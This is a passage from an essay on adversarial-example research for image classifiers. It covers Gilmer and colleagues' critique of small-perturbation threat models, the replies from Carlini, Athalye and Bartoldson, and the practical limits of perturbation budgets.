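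Such agents could change how researchers test defences. Tramèr and colleagues' objection to automation applies to a fixed list of attacks like AutoAttack. An agent that reads the code, guesses the weak point and revises its attack after a failure does roughly what they did by hand.

### Small perturbations and real attackers

In their 2018 paper *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and others challenged the field's focus on small perturbations. They looked for realistic situations in which an attacker needs a change that nobody can notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone uploading a forbidden picture can crop it or add a border, as long as the content viewers want is still visible.

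They also pointed out that an attacker who can choose the picture may not need to perturb it. Bartoldson and colleagues' best adversarially trained network mislabels 6.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker would find an error after trying about 16 on average. With a network that is 99% accurate, it would take about 100, so adversarial training makes the classifier easier for this attacker to fool.

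Carlini, Athalye and colleagues replied in 2019 that small perturbation budgets are precisely defined and already expose weak classifiers. Bartoldson and colleagues add that the lack of a strong defence even for CIFAR-10 is a bad sign for much larger models. Both replies justify using small-norm tests to find weaknesses, but they don't answer Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about defences, because a network that passes such a test may still misclassify a cropped picture and may have lost clean accuracy in order to pass.

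Attacks on commercial image services show that small changes can work outside the laboratory, but they don't show that an attacker has to keep the changes small. A small perturbation budget makes the most sense when a person will also look at the image, as when a doctor checks a medical scan. Even then, the attacker only needs a change that the doctor doesn't question, which may be larger than the usual budgets allow.

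Bartoldson and colleagues want to change the attack so that it produces only images that still show their original class. This would bring the test closer to the definition of an adversarial perturbation. But someone would have to judge whether each image still shows that class, whereas a few lines of code can check an L-infinity budget.
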